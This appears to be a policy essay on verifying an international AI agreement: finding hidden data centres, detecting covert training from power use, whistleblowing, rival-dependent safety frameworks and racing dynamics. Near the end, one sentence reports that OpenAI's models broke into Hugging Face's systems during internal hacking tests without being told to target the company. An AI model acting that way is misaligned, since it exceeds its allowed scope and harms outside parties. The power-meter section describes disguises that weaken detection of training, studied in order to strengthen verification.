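- Detecting hidden capacity means finding existing chips that could be used for a regulated activity and that the verifier doesn't know about.

When a country joins an agreement, its companies declare most of their chips. If tracking then keeps new chips away from unsupervised sites, verifiers have to search only once, for chips that owners left off the original list. A country that never joined supplies no list, so verifiers have to start with what outsiders can learn. That may be quite a lot, because many companies outside an agreement advertise their data centres to customers and investors.

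Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could already solve the first two problems, at least technically. If all else failed, inspectors could cut the power to a supervised site, and governments could halt production of new chips. Governments have no such last resort for a site that nobody has found. Yet the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare focus most on preventing escape, and two of them contain no measures for finding hidden sites.

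### Tracing chips to their owners

The search can start with sales records and company documents. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 78% of the world's frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the remaining chips to China without naming the owners. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

Public sources currently identify the owner but not the building for roughly 12.7 million chips. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate data centres holding about 3 million chips, or 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, so a bigger effort would find more.

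Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The limit isn't reassuring by itself, because a million H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about three days. But one owner would have to gather all of them, and they would need at least 1,000 megawatts of electricity, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces, so a hidden site is likely to be much smaller.

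### What satellites and electricity records can show

Computer chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a large data centre needs cooling equipment that is visible from above. Smaller sites have less distinctive cooling equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 megawatts | Very large cooling plant | Few buildings |
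| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled units | Few buildings of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning | Millions of commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside one this small looks odd. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents does not stand out in this way, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

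Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents and much harder to detect below that. They warn that this figure comes from a single analysis by Joshua Clymer, who built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Those four misses show that small sites are hard to detect, but they are too few to establish where the limit is. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already have better methods than outside researchers.

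The estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think verifiers couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be hard to hide. They say they are very uncertain how well concealment could work.

Electricity records provide a separate check, because a data centre draws power steadily day and night while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A steady 10-megawatt load stands out to an electricity company. It could still be a paper mill, a chemical plant or one of at least 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Below 1 megawatt, too many customers have similar loads for the records to be much use.

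A government can photograph any country from orbit without asking, but it can read electricity records only if the local power company or government cooperates. That cooperation is unlikely in a country that has rejected the regime, so the search is weakest in the places where there are no declarations to start from.

Whether a detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents is good enough depends on what the agreement bans. Four of the eight proposals cap the size of a training run: one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. At 40% of top speed, 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so anyone exceeding that cap in a reasonable time would need a site large enough to notice. The same chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the lowest cap, 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could reach in 29 days at a site that looks like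 a supermarket from above.

### Searching a million buildings

If hidden AI sites are rare, a test that detects almost all of them can still be wrong about most of the buildings it flags. Suppose a country has a million buildings large enough to consider, and 10 of them are hidden AI sites. A satellite test detects 99% of hidden sites and wrongly flags only 0.1% of other buildings. It will find about 10 hidden sites but also flag about 1,000 other buildings, so only about 1% of the flagged buildings will be hidden sites.

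Verifiers can improve on this by adding a second test. Suppose a test based on electricity use detects 90% of hidden sites and wrongly flags 1% of innocent buildings. Used alone, it would produce 10,000 false alarms, far more than the satellite test. If verifiers apply it only to the buildings that the satellite test flagged, it would flag about 9 hidden sites and 10 innocent buildings.

| Stage | Hidden sites still on the list | Innocent buildings still on the list | Share of the list that is hidden sites |
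|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the satellite test | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| After an independent electricity test | 8.9 | 10 | 47% |
| After an electricity test that half the flagged innocent buildings also fail | 8.9 | 500 | 2% |

Before any test, the odds that a building is a hidden site are about 1 to 100,000. A positive result multiplies those odds by the test's detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate, which is 990 for the satellite test and 90 for the electricity test. Since 990 × 90 is 89,100, a building that tests positive on both has odds of about 0.9 to 1, or a 47% chance of being a hidden site.

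Multiplying like this is valid only if the tests make unrelated mistakes, and real tests may not. A refrigerated warehouse has large cooling units on its roof and uses electricity all night, so it could easily fail both. If half the innocent buildings on the satellite list also fail the electricity test, inspectors have 509 buildings to visit instead of 19, as the last row of the table shows. In that case, a third source of evidence unrelated to cooling or power, such as records of chip purchases, might help more than improving either test.

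A participant that accepts inspections could let inspectors into all 19 buildings within a few weeks, or all 509 within a year or so. In a country outside the regime, verifiers may have only the list. Other governments would then have to decide what to do about a building that is slightly more likely than not to be innocent.

### Measuring power inside a known data centre

Once verifiers know where a data centre is, they can put their own meter on its power supply, if the owner lets them. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a way to tell from power use whether a site is training a model when its owner claims to be only running one for customers.

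When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate for a moment, pause to exchange results and start again, about once a second. The site's power use rises and falls with each cycle. Chips that answer customers' questions handle a changing mix of requests, so their power use varies without a steady rhythm. The rhythm of a real training run drifts, for instance when a chip overheats and the others have to wait for it. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a sonar technique that follows a tone as its pitch changes. A simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

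| Behaviour of the operator | Length of observation | Training detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no attempt to hide | 5 minutes | At least 96% | 1% of observations |
| Uses the most effective disguise in the study | 5 minutes | 27% | 1% of observations |
| Uses the same disguise | 1 day | 87% | About 0.1% of runs |

If a test has a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period, an innocent data centre would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues solved this by adding up the evidence from successive periods and raising an alarm only when the total became very unlikely for an innocent site. In 2,000 simulated days of innocent activity, the combined test raised three alarms.

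Only one of the eight kinds of disguise tested was much use against the detection method. It made the model learn less from each calculation, without slowing the chips down. In a trial with a very small model, the most effective version of this disguise needed 93% more computing power to reach the same result. At that rate, a 90-day training run would last almost six months, giving the verifier more time to catch it by other means. Running this test for longer wouldn't always help, because about one disguised run in eight gave so little evidence that the test would probably never have flagged it.

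All these detection rates come from simulated data, because the power records of large data centres are proprietary. The simulation of training relies on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the simulation of customer service themselves and haven't compared it with a real site. Another team, working with real hardware, distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy by taking measurements from a single chip's power cable, but a meter for a whole building gets a much slower and more mixed signal.

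The method also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, and other work, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, could have a similar rhythm. A chip's own power controller can produce one too. Verifiers would need to learn each site's normal patterns. A site with permission to do some training would need further checks, because the meter readings don't show which run produced them.

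Most importantly for non-participants, the method needs a secure meter that the verifier owns, at a site the verifier already knows about. The meter could catch a participant that says it is running customer service but is secretly training a model. It can't help find an unknown data centre, and a developer that never joined has no reason to allow a meter at a known site. In Koopmanschap and Barten's terms, the method helps to prevent escape but not to detect hidden capacity.

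### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People can reveal a site that looks ordinary from outside. Three of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification rely on human sources: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Governments have used all three before, and none needs new technology. Scher and Thiergart think human sources could be ready to help verify an AI agreement in less than a year, while most technical methods would take much longer.

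How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden site has a 2% chance of reporting it.

| People who know | Chance that at least one reports it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 200 | 98% |

These figures are probably too optimistic, because they treat each employee's decision to report as independent. Someone running a secret project would choose loyal staff, and a government could threaten all of them at once. But whistleblowing should still be more reliable at large sites, because they employ more people. Satellite images are also more reliable for large sites.

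Tips can be valuable even if most are wrong, because they narrow the search. Suppose only 5% of tips about hidden sites are true. If the satellite test from the earlier example is positive for a building named in a tip, there is a 98% chance that the building is a hidden site, compared with 1% for a positive result in the search of a million buildings. The Australian paper described such location-specific information as essential for nuclear inspectors.

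Whistleblower programmes are easier to run in participating countries. A government that joins a regime can protect employees who report violations, and California's SB 53 already protects some employees of large developers who report catastrophic risks. Someone in a country outside the regime may be committing a crime by talking to a foreign inspector. Participants could offer such people asylum or money, though rewards also encourage false reports. Interviews depend even more on cooperation, because inspectors need permission to question staff.

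Intelligence agencies don't need permission to investigate, which makes them the most promising source of information on non-participants. But Baker and colleagues note that other countries find it hard to check what an agency tells them. In Iraq, for example, Western agencies underestimated the nuclear programme before 1991. In 2003 the American and British governments used intelligence about banned weapons to justify an invasion, and investigators later found that Iraq had no stockpiles of them and had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. A government accused of hiding a data centre could point to that history, whether or not the accusation was true. An accusation would be more convincing if other countries could confirm it with satellite images they had bought themselves.

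### When dangerous training needs less computing power

Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the amount of computing power below which an enforcement method stops working. For detecting hidden sites, the best available estimate is 10,000 H100-equivalents, from Clymer's analysis. The other two problems have no obvious breaking point, because inspectors can supervise or track each chip individually. More people could commit smaller violations, which makes that work more expensive but not impossible.

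Developers will need fewer chips as training methods improve, and less electricity for each calculation as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s to train today, and better methods again cut that number by two-thirds each year.

| Years from now | H100-equivalents needed | Power with H100s | Power with the newest chips |
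|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 100 megawatts |
| 1 | 33,000 | 33 megawatts | 21 megawatts |
| 2 | 11,000 | 11 megawatts | 4 megawatts |
| 3 | 3,700 | 4 megawatts | 1 megawatt |

Satellites detect a site by its cooling equipment, so detection depends on how much power the site uses and how much heat it gives off. In this example, a developer with the newest chips could train the model at a site below 10 megawatts after about a year and a half, while a developer limited to H100s would have to wait slightly more than two years. Keeping new chips out of unsupervised sites would therefore give verifiers about seven more months to search in this case.

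Smaller sites also resemble more of the buildings around them. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Verifiers could realistically list the first group and ask about each one. The second group is at least seven times as large, and probably far larger, even without counting the hospitals and warehouses that look like small data centres from above.

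The search becomes even harder if developers learn to train one model across many small sites, since no single site would need to be conspicuous. Koopmanschap and Barten expect progress on this and suggest studying whether restrictions on research could slow it, but they don't estimate how much time that might gain. A ban on publishing training methods would also be hard to enforce on researchers in countries outside the agreement.

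Koopmanschap and Barten consider detection the weakest part of enforcement, but they don't recommend concentrating research on it, because progress may be easier on the other two problems. There is a good practical argument for working on chip tracking first. Hidden sites can't exist without chips, and most of the chips that will be in use in five years have not been made yet.

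## What participants do about those who stay out

Even with rewards, penalties and a good search for hidden sites, some capable developers will probably stay outside an opt-in regime. Participants then have to decide how careful to be while those developers continue their work. They can make their own safety commitments depend on what rivals do, keep their commitments regardless and accept some delay, or use their lead to prepare defences. Leading American developers have tried all three to some extent.

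### Commitments that depend on rivals

Most leading developers publish a safety framework for responding to dangerous capabilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted something similar.

Some AI developers' safety frameworks make their commitments depend partly on what rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The clause drew criticism at the time, as Fortune (2025) reported. It may not last, since OpenAI was rewriting the whole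 framework by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, adoption of its protocols may also depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had previously described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Of the industry-wide recommendations, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It makes three promises that depend on competitors:

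| What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it then promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead |
| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' safeguards, delaying as needed |
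| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace a large team of top researchers, or greatly speed up the team's work, in a field such as weapons development or AI.

Anthropic's earlier commitment was less firm than many readers thought. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and that the next version widened this to cover any rival about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The larger change came in 2026. Until then, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and needed a reason to lower them, but it now starts with weaker ones and needs evidence about its rivals before it has to raise them.

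This matters most when nobody knows what the rivals are doing. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. The promise to match competitors' safeguards requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one capable developer that publishes nothing and admits no inspectors could keep the promise from ever taking effect. A non-participant's secrecy would then affect the safeguards on a participant's models as well as on its own.

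Anthropic defends the change mainly by arguing that the total risk depends on many developers. If a careful company paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund add that strict thresholds gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached one. They conclude that openly dropping a promise is better than leaving one in place that the company wouldn't honour.

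They also give good reasons to regret the change. The old promise made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. An actual pause would have been a credible warning and might have pushed governments to act. Companies that copied Anthropic's framework may now weaken theirs without adding the public risk reports that Anthropic introduced in exchange.

These clauses could also trigger one another. If an outsider's release led one participant to relax its safeguards, that participant's next model might give a second participant grounds to do the same. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival limits this, but OpenAI would judge both companies' safeguards itself. The argument from honesty seems right, because a promise that nobody expects a company to keep protects no one, but it doesn't explain why uncertainty about rivals should favour weaker safeguards.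 A company could be just as honest with a clause that kept strong safeguards in place until it had published its evidence that a rival had abandoned them.

### How much caution a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of a careful developer with rivals close behind. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

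Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. The rival can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The rival therefore prefers to overtake if *s* is greater than Δ ÷ *e*, and the most safety the leader can afford is

*s* = Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

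For example, suppose that full precautions take 12 months and the leader is three months ahead, so Δ is 0.25. If each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, *e* is 1 and the leader can take only three months of precautions. The chance of disaster is then 75%. If each team values a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, *e* is 0.5 and the leader can take six months of precautions. This lowers the chance of disaster to 50%, as doubling the lead would.

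Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger, and so can information about capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners that it wouldn't have if it were guessing. Compute reports have this drawback because they can show everyone how close the race is. It's less of a problem for reports about safeguards, since a leader that learns its rivals are careful has less reason to hurry.

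The table extends the example as a rough test of Anthropic's argument. It assumes an *e* of 1 and compares a leader that cuts its precautions to stay ahead with one that keeps all 12 months of precautions whatever happens.

| Rivals | Chance of disaster if the leader cuts precautions to win | Chance of disaster if the leader keeps them all |
|---|---|---|
| One, three months behind | 75% | 25% |
| Two, three and four months behind | 75% | 92% |

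With one rival, the careful leader loses the race, but the rival has to skip only about three months of precautions to overtake it and keeps the other nine. The world is much safer than if the leader had raced. With two rivals, those two race each other, and the one in front has time for only the one month of precautions that its lead allows. The result is worse than if the original leader had skipped precautions and won. Anthropic's argument therefore holds when several careless developers are close together behind it, but not when there is only one.

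The model also assumes that the race ends when someone wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, developers release similar AI systems within months of each other, and any of them could cause a disaster. A leader that cuts corners to stay ahead adds its own risk without removing anyone else's, so the case for racing is weaker in both rows.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

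Anthropic has also accepted some delay without waiting for its rivals. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data.) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted better alignment and protection for the model's weights, and that no safety incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

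Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the finished model is also six weeks late, its developer would lose nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and 12 to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one.

The effect on the arrival of dangerous AI is probably much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's research continues while the training run is delayed.

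The group expects more from waiting periods, during which a developer may not use a new model to help build the next one. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is experimenting with 14 days.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

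These are medians of very wide ranges. The estimates for the 14-day waiting period assume that it stays in force throughout rapid automation. For the longer waiting period, the group generously assumed that it would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

The small figure of two or three days measures only the postponement, not the better security and alignment that were Anthropic's stated purpose. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, it may keep them from someone who would never join any verification regime. Outsiders will need evidence of that improvement before they can judge whether the delay was worthwhile.

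No company can postpone the first dangerous model by more than its lead over the next developer. If Anthropic were four weeks ahead of a rival that kept going, a six-week delay would postpone that model by four weeks at most. A joint delay would avoid this problem among participants, though they could still lose ground to outsiders. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*.

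Lifland and Amodei disagree about how much time is needed to make the risks of AI very small. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the right choices can achieve this, and rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing to China. Nobody knows how many years safety research will take, but Lifland is right that a lead of 6 to 12 months is too short to allow a delay of several years. If safety research does take that long, participants can't wait for it unless the main non-participants slow down too.

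### Preparing defences before others catch up

Participants can also use a lead to prepare for when everyone has the same capability. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, makes this case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She uses "adaptation buffer" to mean the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. Governments can rarely stop a capability from spreading, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling, but they can learn from the first models what is coming and strengthen defences before others have it.

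A developer might find that its new model can discover serious security flaws in common software. It could withhold the model from the public and give it to the companies that maintain the software, so that they can find and repair the flaws first. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window" of this kind and proposes giving defenders advanced AI.

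Suppose the model finds 1,000 flaws. The table shows how many would remain when a non-participant releases an equally capable model without safeguards.

| Time before the non-participant catches up | Flaws left if defenders fix half of the remainder each month | Flaws left if they fix half every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 125 | 707 |
| 6 months | 16 | 500 |
| 12 months | Fewer than 1 | 250 |

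A large software company may manage the faster rate. A hospital that has to test every update on its medical equipment may be closer to the slower one, and three months would help it very little. So the benefit of a buffer depends on how quickly defenders work as well as on how long it lasts. Governments can help defenders work faster without any non-participant's consent.

Models that anyone can download may match the best closed models after only about three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (2025) estimated this lag using an index that combines many benchmarks. A year earlier, Epoch AI had put it at about a year. Benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open models, because developers can tune a model to do well on them, and the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter than the average. Amodei said that American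 companies usually lead by at most 6 to 12 months, which is compatible with a lag of about three months.

Many American companies already use the Chinese open-weight models that are catching up. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American firms were turning to these models because they are cheap, perform well and are easy to adapt. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes their findings. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor. They consider this use a security risk, warn that replacing the models later could take years, and want to keep them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

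This use of open-weight models shows that many relying parties treat non-participants' models like any others, even in the country where most of the leading participants are based. The chairs also recommend building up American open models. That would reduce dependence on China. But anyone could download those models and remove their safeguards too, so it would do little to lengthen the adaptation period.

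China has much less computing power than its models' performance might suggest. Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took all of Colossus 2 a month would take Horinger more than 14 months. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and Huawei's chips use more energy for the same work.

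Comparing two sites doesn't show how much computing power each country has in total, and Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad. Still, if computing power at the largest site determined progress, Chinese models would probably be years behind instead of months. Developers can make up some of the difference by learning from published research, using chips more efficiently and training on the output of stronger models. Chip controls may therefore do more to limit how many people a Chinese developer can serve, or how many experiments it can run, than to lengthen the adaptation period.

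Delay and preparation can work against each other. A company that postpones training uses up its lead over outsiders, which leaves defenders less time once its model is ready. Postponing only the general release gives defenders more time, because they can use the model while rivals cannot yet copy its answers. Building a dangerous capability early also creates risks. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests of their hacking ability, although nobody had told them to target the company.

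Some dangers also have no quick fix comparable to a software update. Better disease surveillance and stocks of protective equipment would help against an engineered virus, but they take years to build. It's even less clear how the public could prepare in a few months for a model that had escaped its developer's control.

### Whether opt-in rules burden only the careful

Participants spend time and money on all of this, while non-participants don't have to. Critics can therefore argue that opt-in rules slow down careful developers, who least need slowing, but not careless ones. Defenders reply that participants are working out methods that governments can later require all developers to use.

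Good evidence supports the reply. Williams and Freund trace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules for advanced models partly to the voluntary frameworks that began with Anthropic's. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which adapts parts of its voluntary one to meet legal requirements. It serves as OpenAI's official framework under California law and as the public summary specified in the EU Code. A large developer that never wanted a safety framework now has to publish one to operate in California.

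Amodei describes a second way for good practices to spread, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done this. This is his own account of his company's influence. The method can work only on developers that compete for the same staff or customers, which excludes anonymous developers who strip the safeguards from open models.

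In September, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, like METR's team at Anthropic, for the whole industry, and the White House Accord called for outside auditors or evaluators before the end of the month. The Accord had other origins, including Zuckerberg's draft, so Anthropic's example may not have been decisive. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison of these evaluators to bank regulators, arguing that regulators are effective only when the government can impose serious penalties. The evaluators can still find problems and publish some of them, as METR has, but they can't make a company fix them.

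The laws have also copied only some parts of the voluntary frameworks. SB 53 leaves out the most demanding promise in Anthropic's original policy, which was to stop training when its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that promise less than two months after the law took effect, saying that rivals might not stop. That was also the best reason for lawmakers to make stopping compulsory.
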